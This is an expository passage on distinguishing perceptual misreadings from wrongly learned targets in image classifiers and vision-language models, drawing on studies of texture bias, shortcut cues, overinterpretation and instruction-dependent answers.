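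Even if a network answers correctly when shown an object from a well-chosen angle, it may have learned a target that depends on the pose. Photographs rarely show buses upside down, so the training labels may fit "upright school bus" nearly as well as "school bus". A network that had learned the narrower target would answer correctly once the bus was upright, and so would one that had learned "school bus" but couldn't recognize upside-down buses. With people, the experimenter can leave the bus upside down and let them look for longer. If they then name it correctly, their target includes upside-down buses.

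## Which results point to a different learned target?

Two kinds of result might still point to a different learned target after better pictures and new angles have removed ordinary misreadings. One is an error that a network keeps making on clear images that share some feature. The other is a correct answer on an image that people can't read, which shows that the network relies on something people don't. Both can also occur when the learned target is right.

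### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) reported the best-known systematic error in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They suspected that convolutional networks (CNNs) recognise objects by surface texture rather than shape. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, but these look so unlike photographs that unfamiliarity could explain the failures. The team therefore made more natural-looking pictures that combined the shape of one category with the texture of another.

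They made 1,280 "cue-conflict" images with style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. The sources were 160 photographs of objects and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin. The four networks in the test had classified all of these source images correctly. People were told that there was no right or wrong answer, then saw each cue-conflict image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories.

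ResNet-50 labelled an ordinary photograph of a cat "tabby cat" with 71.1% confidence. When the same cat had elephant skin, its top answer was "Indian elephant", with 63.9%. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was:

| | Answers that followed the shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
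| VGG16 | 17.2% |

Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet with every picture redone in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer predicted the label. Its share of shape answers was 81%. Since the same design could learn to follow shape, the preference for texture came largely from the training pictures.

Texture is a plausible wrong target because it fits ordinary labels well. The team also tested networks that can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects. These networks still had the right label among their top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. When trained and tested on the repainted pictures, they reached only 10.0%.

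### Taking away one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the cue-conflict experiment did not compare shape and texture fairly. The textures included colours and pieces of outline, so an answer that seems to follow texture may follow one of those instead. Style transfer also painted the texture over the background, so texture covered more of the picture than the shape did. People answered by clicking icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have encouraged them to look for shapes.

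Their alternative is to weaken one cue at a time and see how much accuracy falls. They cut pictures into a coarse grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall shape, or used a finer grid to disrupt local shape, such as the outline of an ear. A smoothing filter weakened texture while keeping most edges, and converting the picture to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs, with each person seeing only one version of each. The table gives the share of their original accuracy that they kept:

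| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks relied mainly on local shape and had no inherent bias towards texture. But the disruptions weren't equally strong. By the team's measures, and with almost the same settings, the smoothing filter left 52% of the texture, while the finer shuffle left only 18% of the shape. If a network keeps 80% of its accuracy after smoothing, that may be because it hardly needs texture or because half of the texture is still there.

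Shuffled pieces are also an unfamiliar distortion, with false edges where pieces meet. Modern training often hides or mixes parts of pictures, and the team acknowledges that this could make shuffled pictures more familiar to the network. Some of the rise from 28% to 62% may therefore come from practice with broken-up pictures rather than a change in what the network looks for. Training a second network on shuffled pictures would help separate these explanations.

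The two experiments can also both be right, because suppression tests which cues a network needs on ordinary pictures, while conflict tests which cue it follows when they point to different labels. For example, a network might give each label 3 points if the texture fits and 2 if the shape fits, then pick the label with the most points. On an ordinary cat picture, "cat" gets 5 points. It still wins with 2 points without the texture, or 3 without the shape, so removing either cue alone doesn't change the label. But if the cat has elephant skin, "elephant" wins by 3 points to 2. Conflict is the more direct way to find a wrong target, because the candidate targets require different answers.

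A cue-conflict test only works if both cues are readable, and in many of the original images they weren't. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that when ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose from all 1,000 labels, they named the shape in 4% of the images, the texture in 21%, and neither in the other three quarters. People also disagreed a lot about which textures they saw.

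The usual score hides this because it is a ratio. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that names them in 80% and 20%. The score can even rise as a network gets worse. When Kim and colleagues stored networks' numbers with less and less precision, the usual score indicated a growing preference for shape, but their own test showed that the networks were becoming worse at using both cues.

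The new set of images shows shape and texture separately, using categories that people can recognise from one or the other. On this set, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the old images. The new figure is a better measure of whether a network can use each cue. It is weaker evidence about the target, because an image with only one cue can't show which cue the network would follow if both were present. It also depends on the categories chosen to represent each cue.

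Even a clean conflict result doesn't show whether the network failed to detect the cat's shape or detected it but didn't use it. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier work that found information about shape in networks' deeper layers, though the networks don't consistently use it to classify. This makes a purely perceptual mistake less likely. The right answer is also debatable, because nobody who labelled ImageNet had to decide what to call a cat with elephant skin. People's answers show which label they would have wanted, but the training labels never ruled out "elephant".

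### Building disputed images on purpose

Experimenters can more easily be sure of the right answer if they design the two targets from the start. HappyFaces, a benchmark from the company Aligned AI, does this with photographs of faces that have a word written across them. In the labelled training pictures, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" and every other face has "SAD". A classifier that classifies by the word and one that classifies by the expression therefore fit the labels equally well, but they give different answers for a smiling face marked "SAD".

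The benchmark's makers designed it to test what they call concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept safely beyond the situations in which a system learned it. The algorithm gets a second, unlabelled set of pictures, some of them mixed in this way, and has to produce both classifiers. By labelling a single mixed picture, a person can then indicate which classifier was intended. Mostly random behaviour scores 75%, so only higher scores count. The task is harder when mixed pictures are rare. One earlier algorithm worked best when they made up about half of the unlabelled set, much more than anyone could expect from ordinary photographs.

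The same pictures can test a classifier that has already been trained. Its answers to a few sharp mixed pictures should show whether it follows the word or the face. The experimenter can then blur the two parts separately. If the classifier follows the word, blurring the face won't change its answers, but it will misjudge the expression more often as the word gets sharper, as the model predicted for disputed images. This is stronger evidence than a rising error curve on unexplained photographs, because the experimenter knows the competing target.

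An experimenter testing a classifier can crop each picture to the word or the face, and should use everything known about the likely wrong targets. Cropping would be cheating in a contest, where the algorithm is supposed to discover the two features itself. Wrong targets often come from the way the training pictures were collected. For example, Waterbirds, a 2020 set of pictures, combines land birds and water birds with backgrounds that usually match.

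When nobody knows what the wrong target might be, a method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022) could help find candidates. It trains several classifiers that all fit the training labels but differ as much as possible on other pictures. An experimenter could run these classifiers on many unlabelled photographs and pick out the ones they disagree on. A handful of classifiers can't cover every possible target, though, so they might all agree on a picture that another target would label differently.

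### Other reasons for lasting errors

An experimenter should check the labels before treating a lasting error as a sign of a wrong target. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed every mistake that a large vision transformer made on about 20,000 ImageNet pictures. The network made 676 apparent mistakes, even though experts had already listed several acceptable labels for many of these pictures. Five reviewers examined the mistakes, discussed their disagreements, and decided that in 298 cases the network was right, the picture was unclear, or the official label was wrong. In the title's example, the network answered "bagel" for an unbaked bagel labeled "dough".

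That left 378 real mistakes. The reviewers called about 40% of them major, meaning obviously wrong to anyone who understood the categories. Problems with the labels therefore explain a large share of the apparent errors on this set, but far from all of them. The reviewers looked only at pictures that the network had got "wrong", so they couldn't find cases where its answer matched a bad label. A fair audit would also include a random sample of the pictures it had apparently got right.

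Bad training labels can also cause errors. The team found 797 test pictures with pixel-for-pixel copies in ImageNet's training set, each labeled differently there. ResNet-50 matched the official test label for 26.9% of these pictures, and for 40.2% after the researchers removed the copies and retrained it. Searching the training set for copies is therefore a quick and useful check on any persistent error.

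A second possibility is that the network never learned to make the distinction. In 64% of the remaining mistakes, it confused two similar things that both had a label, such as a kuvasz and a Great Pyrenees, two breeds of large white dog. Its learned target may treat them as one kind. To check this, the experimenter can show it many clear pictures of both breeds and estimate d′ from its answers. A high d′ suggests that the problem is the particular picture it got wrong. If d′ is near zero, the experimenter can train a small classifier on the network's internal signals. If that classifier can tell the breeds apart, the signals contain the difference, but the network doesn't use it in its answers.

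In another 14% of the mistakes, the picture contained something with no ImageNet label of its own, and the network gave it the label of something similar. For instance, it answered "hamster" for a picture that contained a chinchilla and whose correct label was "syringe". Such an error is very weak evidence of what the network has learned to call a syringe.

Repeated misreadings, like that of the hairless cat, are the hardest errors to distinguish from a wrong target. The reviewers attributed 14% of the mistakes to misleading cues, often in the surroundings. For some of these, they looked up the ten training pictures that produced the most similar internal signals in the network. The network had labelled a hammer standing upright outdoors as a shovel, and all ten of the most similar training pictures showed shovels standing upright outdoors. No other hammer in the test set was upright or outdoors.

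If a network labels a hammer standing upright outdoors "shovel", an experimenter could vary the object and the scene separately to find out why. If a broom standing upright outdoors is also labeled "shovel", and a shovel lying on a workbench isn't, the label depends on pose and setting, which suggests a wrong target. If the broom and the shovel are both labeled correctly, the network has more likely misread this one hammer.

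In another case, the wrong answer was "dishwasher", and eight of the ten nearest training pictures showed cluttered dishes with no machine in view. If those pictures were labeled "dishwasher", the network had correctly learned from its training labels to apply that word to cluttered dishes. A sharper picture of the dishes would only have made it more confident in the wrong answer.

Checking whether other networks make the same mistake also helps. Vasudevan and colleagues collected 68 pictures on which at least three of four differently trained networks made a major error. A later network classified 42 of them correctly, so most were clear enough to classify. Once a shared gap in training has been ruled out, errors that several networks share are good candidates for a wrong target that they all learned.

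### Confident answers from a few pixels

The second kind of result is success where people fail. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the smallest part of a picture that a network needs. Starting with the whole picture, they repeatedly blanked out the pixel that mattered least to the network's confidence in its answer. They kept the smallest set S of pixels for which

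$$f_c(x_S) \ge \tau,$$

where $x_S$ is the picture with everything outside S blanked out, $f_c$ is the network's confidence in its original answer c, and τ is a threshold such as 99%.

On CIFAR-10, whose pictures have 1,024 pixels each, the networks needed fewer than 5% of the pixels on average to remain 99% confident. When the researchers kept 5% of every test picture, about 51 pixels, one network scored 92.5%, the same as on whole pictures. Four people averaged 19.2% on such reduced pictures, compared with 10% for guessing. On ImageNet, a network needed about 9% of the pixels to remain 90% confident, and many of those were near the border. For a pizza, the pixels traced the plate and the table, and for a giant panda, they included bamboo.

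Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, because the network treats pixels that mean nothing to people as strong evidence. To test whether the networks were just overconfident, they trained new networks on the remnants alone. These scored about 92% to 95% on remnants of new pictures, depending on the network design. The researchers concluded that the pixels contain real statistical patterns that hold across the collection, so a network could rely on them and still do well on the benchmark.

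Leakage from the masks could also explain the retraining result. The original network chose which pixels to keep in each picture, so the mask may reveal its answer, as a grey patch in the outline of a cat would. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) reports significant leaks of this kind on real data, and *Don't be fooled* (2023) makes the same objection to retraining. As a precaution, Carter's team selected pixels using the network's predicted label instead of the true one, but the mask could still leak the prediction. A new network that read predictions from the masks would be about as accurate as the original, and the new networks did reach 92.49%, compared with 92.52% for the original design on whole pictures.

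The search also limits what the result shows about the target. There are more than 10^80 ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, so a search guided by the network's confidence may find a set that triggers the right answer even if the network relies on something else in whole pictures. One network classified its own remnants with 94.8% accuracy, but another network of the same design classified them with 25.8% accuracy. The researchers take this as a sign that many different patterns fit the labels. The gap also means a remnant from one network is poor evidence of what networks in general have learned.

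The more readable remnants are still useful clues. If bamboo is enough for the network to classify an image confidently as "panda", the network may have learned to detect bamboo, or it may use bamboo as one piece of evidence for a panda. Testing it on a picture of bamboo without a panda and one of a panda on bare concrete would help to tell which.

### Recorded race in X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, a task radiologists generally believed was impossible. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient from a group gets a higher score for that group than a randomly chosen patient from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. For Black patients, the AUC on chest X-rays was between 0.94 and 0.99, and it stayed at 0.96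 or above on X-rays from hospitals that hadn't supplied the training images. In the bell-curve model, AUC equals Φ(d′/√2), so an AUC of 0.97 corresponds to a d′ of about 2.7.

The networks still performed better than chance on heavily degraded images. Those trained on images with the coarse detail filtered out did well even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. The AUC stayed above 0.95 down to a resolution of 160 by 160 pixels, and was better than chance even at 4 by 4. It was 0.74 to 0.80 on noisy images and 0.64 to 0.72 on blurred ones. Performance on one ninth of the image was usually almost as good as on the whole image.

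The researchers couldn't find out what the networks were detecting. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, diagnoses at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build 0.65. Their summary also lists an AUC of 0.75 for a network trained on images with diseases equally distributed. Disease may therefore matter more than the other checks suggest, unless that network had fewer images to learn from.

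The chest X-ray result doesn't apply to every kind of scan. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex well from heart ultrasounds, but their predictions of race were less accurate and didn't carry over well between institutions. The race predictions seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large sets of patients.

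The networks that predict race from X-rays learned what they were trained to predict, which was recorded race, so they don't have a wrong target in any obvious sense. The degraded images show that information about race is spread widely through an X-ray, much as retraining showed that blurred mammograms still contained evidence of some lesions. The concern is that networks trained to find disease might use the same information without people being able to see it. But a network can have access to a cue without using it, so success at predicting race doesn't show what a pneumonia detector has learned.

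### When the extra cue and the class disagree

The deciding test is to show the network images in which the extra cue conflicts with the intended class. Carter and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that based its decisions on rulers. Dermatologists had placed rulers next to lesions they already suspected, so rulers were correlated with cancer in the images. The experimenter can photograph the same harmless mole with and without a ruler beside it, and any change in the classifier's answer comes from the ruler.

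If the answer changes, the network uses the ruler, but this could still be for either reason. It may have learned "ruler", or it may have learned "cancer" and treat the ruler as extra evidence, which would be sensible if rulers really do make cancer more likely. Varying the quality of the picture of the mole, while keeping the ruler in plain view, separates these cases. Suppose that in training a ruler multiplied the odds of cancer by nine. In the model used earlier, the networks would call a harmless mole with a ruler "cancer" this often:

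| Harmless mole with a ruler | d′ = 0 | d′ = 1 | d′ = 2 | d′ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned "cancer", ignores rulers | 50% | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| Learned "cancer", uses rulers as evidence | 100% | 96% | 54% | 7% |
| Learned "ruler" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last two networks are almost impossible to tell apart when the mole is hard to see. The one that uses rulers as evidence is nearly always right when the view is clear, because the mole then outweighs the ruler. So the experimenter needs many clear pictures before deciding that the target is wrong.

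The difference disappears if the cue and the class always matched in training. If a network saw a ruler beside every cancer and beside nothing else, its training would not teach it to give even the clearest mole more weight than the ruler. The same is true of the word in HappyFaces. In such cases, a network that learned to treat the ruler as decisive evidence of cancer gives the same answers as one that learned to detect rulers, and only new training pictures can separate the two.

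Medical image collections often already contain the images needed for this test. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 or pneumonia but had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. The informative X-rays are those of sick patients from hospitals that mostly supplied X-rays of healthy patients, or the reverse.

For race, the experimenter would compare patients whose disease status was unusual for their group in the training data. If a pneumonia detector has learned that one group has the disease more often, it will raise more false alarms in that group when the X-rays are poor, but these should mostly disappear when the X-rays are good enough to show whether disease is present. False alarms that persist on good X-rays would suggest that group membership has become part of the target. The experimenter must confirm each diagnosis independently,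 for example with a laboratory test. If doctors had missed the disease more often in one group, the training labels would contain that error, and a network that reproduced it would look accurate when scored against them.

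## Does the test work on vision-language models?

In a typical vision-language model, an image encoder turns patches of the picture into lists of numbers, a small connecting network converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model answers a question about the picture in words. The language model is trained mostly on text, so it contains a lot of information about what is usual, such as how many legs a horse has.

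A cat detector's target is fixed by training, but a vision-language model's target also depends on the question. The model's answer to question $q$ about picture $x$ is $L_q(r(x))$. A wrong answer therefore has more possible sources, but the experimenter can also vary the question.

### Three sources of a wrong answer

Suppose a model is shown a picture of a horse edited to have five legs, and it answers "four" when asked how many legs the horse has. It may have misread the picture, defaulted to the usual number for a horse, or interpreted the question as being about horses in general.

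Better pictures should affect these errors differently. In the model used earlier, suppose that the only possible answers are "four" and "five", and that an observer who relies on what is usual starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of four:

| Wrong answers about a five-legged horse | d′ = 0 | d′ = 1 | d′ = 2 | d′ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the picture alone | 50% | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| Weighs the picture against the usual number | 100% | 100% | 90% | 20% |
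| Always gives the usual number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Takes the question to be about horses in general | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The second observer resembles the network that used rulers as evidence of cancer, but its starting odds are much stronger. It still gets a fifth of the answers wrong on pictures clear enough for the first observer to make almost no errors. The experimenter can tell the last two observers apart by asking a clearer question, but not by improving the picture. Asked about "the horse in this picture", the last one should answer "five".

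None of this would show up with ordinary horses, because the last three observers would nearly always be right about them, even if the picture were blank. A model whose accuracy hardly falls as ordinary pictures get worse may not be using the pictures much. An easy way to check is to ask the same questions with a blank picture.

### Sorting the failures

Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, sorted the failures of two models into three main kinds. Object blindness means missing a prominent object. Semantic drift means naming the right object but getting something like its colour or action wrong. Prior bias means giving an answer that is plausible for such a scene but doesn't depend on what the picture shows. GPT-4o, an older language model, labelled 100 failures from each model on a set of questions about photographs. The percentages work out to these counts:

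| | Small model (0.5 billion parameters) | Large model (7 billion, compressed) |
|---|---|---|
| Object blindness | 19 | 15 |
| Semantic drift | 50 | 28 |
| Prior bias | 3 | 11 |
| Spatial or counting error | 19 | 24 |
| Other | 9 | 22 |

The larger model's stronger language component may explain why it showed more prior bias, but the two models also differ in design and numerical precision. A more serious problem is that GPT-4o labeled the errors using only the question, the correct answer and the model's answer. The labels therefore describe what the wrong answers look like, and can't establish whether "four legs" came from misreading the picture or from relying on the usual number.

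These failures also came from undistorted pictures. Erol tested blur separately, on 100 pictures that both models had answered correctly, and each model got three wrong after blurring. Nobody sorted those errors by type, and there were too few to show whether blur causes one kind of failure more than another.

The larger model's confidence wouldn't have helped either. It gave its answers to the 2,000 questions an average probability of 0.999, but only 55.6% were right. Comparing confidence in right and wrong answers, as advised earlier, doesn't help when a model's confidence is close to 1 for almost every answer.

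Follow-up questions can get closer to the cause. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, used them in a study of nine models from 2017 to 2025. Half of the 200 pictures were ordinary photographs and half were film scenes with complicated social behaviour. If one of the newer models left an important object out of its description, the researchers asked whether it could see anything at that place, and then what the object was. This separated three errors:

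- In a detection error, the model doesn't find the object.
- In a recognition error, it finds the object but gives it the wrong name.
- In a scene understanding error, it names the object correctly when asked, but had left it out of the description.

The researchers also counted hallucinations, which are objects that appear in the description but not in the picture. All four kinds of error were rare in the five newest models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. The older models made many more errors, especially on the film scenes. Part of the improvement could come from the method, because for the older models the researchers inspected an object detector's output instead of asking questions. Follow-up questions can also give hints, since asking what a person is holding suggests that they are holding something.

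Scene understanding errors show why the prompt's wording matters. The prompt for the newer models included an instruction to leave out objects that don't help to explain the scene. One model recognised a hospital ward but didn't mention it, so it may have given the ward less weight than people did, which a sharper image wouldn't correct.

The fifth kind of error, spatial dependence, remained in the newest models. The researchers covered a third of each picture at a time and found that the regions that mattered to the model's description sometimes differed from those that mattered to people's. This comparison is noisy because it used only three regions per picture, and these errors reduced the quality of the descriptions least.

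### Driving scenes

Cheng and Li (2026), in *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, applied motion blur, darkness and occlusion to street photographs, each at three strengths. They measured how well segmentation networks, which label every pixel as road, pedestrian and so on, performed on the degraded photographs. Separately, they tested three vision-language models on the same pictures. They conclude that the models' descriptions can fail severely even when segmentation gets only modestly worse.

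Their own figures support this only weakly. These are the results for motion blur, with the segmentation score of the best network on clear pictures and the errors of Qwen2-VL, the one model of the three that answers in free text:

| | Segmentation score (1 is perfect) | Share of named objects that weren't there | Pictures with a safety-critical object left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.77 | 12% | 72% |
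| Mild blur | 0.73 | 12% | 68% |
| Medium blur | 0.59 | 20% | 76% |
| Severe blur | 0.43 | 17% | 86% |

Mild blur lowered the segmentation score slightly but didn't make the descriptions worse. The larger errors came with blur that also badly damaged segmentation. Most of the omissions also occurred on clear pictures, so lost detail can't explain them. Some may come from how the model understood the task, because describing a scene doesn't obviously require mentioning every traffic sign.

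The safety judgements are even harder to interpret. Cheng and Li asked the models whether it was safe to drive on and counted unclear answers as failures. Qwen2-VL failed on 98% to 100% of pictures in every condition, but they could extract a decision from only 2% to 22% of its answers. The failure rate mostly reflects answers that weren't in the expected form.

The study gives a good reason not to rely on an average segmentation score. Pedestrians and traffic signs became unreadable much sooner than roads and buildings, so a picture can still have a respectable score when it no longer shows enough detail to answer a question about pedestrians.

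### Can the model tell how well it sees?

An experimenter could save a lot of work by asking the model whether it had trouble seeing the picture. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) tested a closely related ability, whether models can predict how much their accuracy falls when pictures are degraded. They showed each model three example questions with pictures at one level of degradation and asked what percentage of 100 such questions it would answer correctly. They then compared the predicted fall in accuracy with the real one. The tasks were reading text, finding small details, recognising attributes and reading values from charts.

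Under blur, 24 of 25 open models predicted a fall in accuracy, and 23 predicted too large a fall. Under occlusion, 23 predicted a fall and 18 predicted too large a fall. Many predictions went down to zero, while actual accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell only to the level of guessing. This error is less serious than it seems, because guessing among four options gets 25% right. A model that predicts 0% may be correct that it can't see the answer and wrong only in leaving out lucky guesses.

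Every open model underestimated how much its accuracy would fall as the number of objects to count in a picture rose, and 22 of 27 predicted nearly the same accuracy for 21 to 50 objects as for one to three. So a model can misread a picture without reporting any difficulty.

In every condition, the average fall among the other models predicted nearly every model's fall better than that model's own prediction did. On the four kinds of distortion, GPT-6.1 Terra missed the true fall by only 2 points more than the average did, Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 3 points more, and the open models by 15 points more. A statement like "the picture was too blurred for me" may therefore reflect general knowledge that blur makes pictures hard to read, rather than how the model read that particular picture. Such a statement is a reason to try a clearer picture, but weak evidence that the error was perceptual.

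The probabilities that a model gives its own answers are more informative than its stated predictions. Kim and Moon removed whatever the other models' results could predict, then checked whether the remainder tracked how much each model lost at lower resolution. The correlation was 0.23 for answer probabilities and 0.13 for stated predictions, and the second figure wasn't clearly different from zero. Even 0.23 is modest, and because it comes from averages over groups of questions, it is little guide to a single answer. Across kinds of tasks, the confidence that models stated right after answering was about as uninformative as their advance predictions.

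### Changing the target by instruction

An experimenter has to retrain an ordinary classifier to change its target, but a new instruction may be enough for a vision-language model, with no change to the picture. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, using the cue-conflict images, such as the cat with elephant skin. When asked a neutral question, most models chose the shape more often than the texture, in 53% to 74% of the answers that matched either. The researchers then asked the models to identify the shape or the texture.

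The share of shape answers from InternVL-Chat 1.1 ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the prompt. The share of answers that matched neither cue hardly changed, so the prompts weren't just causing more errors. For many images, the model must have been able to recognize both cues, and the prompt determined which one it reported. The most effective prompts came from an automated search on the same images used to score them, so an ordinary instruction would probably have less effect.

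The answer probabilities gave little sign of the cue, shape or texture, that the model did not choose. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the two most probable answers included both the shape and the texture for only 17.7% of the images. An experimenter who checked only the second most probable answer would therefore miss much of what the model could detect.

People don't completely follow instructions either. Gavrikov and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people told to ignore shape still chose it about 70% of the time, compared with 96% under a neutral instruction.

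In a later, stricter test, Li, Li and colleagues (*Seeing or Knowing?*, 2026) showed six models pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as the Eiffel Tower in a desert. They asked each question twice, once telling the model to consider only the picture and once to ignore it. A model passed an item only if it favoured the right answer both times. On average, the models passed 14.7% of the items with pictures and 43.4% when a written sentence replaced the picture. They were about equally good at ignoring pictures and sentences, but followed a sentence 73.9% of the time and a picture only 45.7%.

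Li and colleagues tested whether the models had lost the visual information by training an image generator to redraw pictures from the signals in a model's last layer. They trained it only on ordinary photographs, so it had not learned to draw animals with the wrong number of legs. Three models had almost completely failed to count the legs of such animals, yet 93% to 98% of the redrawn animals had the unusual number. Li and colleagues conclude that the models perceive the legs but don't use that information when they answer. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) also attributes errors to how models resolve conflicts between what a picture shows, such as a blue banana, and what is usual.

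The redrawn pictures rule out one perceptual failure, the encoder discarding the extra leg, but they don't show that the model ever counted five legs. A trained image generator may extract information that the language model can't turn into a number, just as a small classifier can find a difference between dog breeds that a network doesn't use in its answers.

It is also easier to steer models towards some targets than others. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested models on colour words printed in ink of a different colour, and the models mostly favoured the word. Adjusting their internal signals towards the word reliably changed their preference, but adjusting them towards the ink colour worked less well.

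### A two-by-two test

Varying the picture and the instruction together separates explanations that neither can separate alone. For the five-legged horse, the experimenter would make a clear and a degraded version, and ask about each in two ways. One is the ordinary question, and the other is an explicit instruction to count the legs visible in this picture. Each of the four combinations needs its own conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. The most informative patterns are:

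| Degraded, ordinary question | Clear, ordinary question | Degraded, explicit instruction | Clear, explicit instruction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | wrong | right | The model misread the degraded picture |
| wrong | right | right | right | The degraded picture was readable, but the model fell back on the usual answer |
| wrong | wrong | right | right | The model took the question differently, or the usual answer overrode a readable picture |
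| wrong | wrong | wrong | right | The model needs both a clear picture and an explicit instruction |
| right | wrong | right | right | The clear picture contains a cue that the model follows by default |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | A repeated misreading, a target that the instruction didn't change, or an instruction that the model can't follow |

The cat with elephant skin could produce the fifth pattern, because blur may remove the skin texture but leave the outline. The model would then answer "cat" until the picture is sharp enough to show the skin. A milder rewording helps interpret the third pattern. If the wording "the horse in this picture" is enough to get the answer "five", the model had probably misunderstood the question.

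An explicit instruction can also hint at the answer, because a request to count carefully suggests that the number is unusual. The experimenter should therefore give the same instruction with pictures of ordinary horses. If the model then answers "five" for 60% of the five-legged horses and 50% of the ordinary ones, its d′ is only 0.25, which means the instruction has mostly made it more likely to answer "five" for any horse.

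It also helps to check on clear pictures that the model can follow two opposite instructions. The 14.7% pass rate suggests that many models would fail, which would make the last pattern impossible to interpret. Li and colleagues raised the rate to 52.7% by training the models further on only one of their five kinds of question. But a retrained model's success wouldn't show which question the original model was answering.

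Finally, the design assumes that an instruction changes the model's target but not how it reads the picture. The image encoder usually has no access to the question, so its output is the same under both instructions. But later layers combine the picture with the words, and an instruction to count may make the model better at counting. The experimenter can test for this with pictures that have no usual answer, such as marbles in a bowl. If the explicit instruction makes the model more accurate on those too, it has improved how the model reads pictures.
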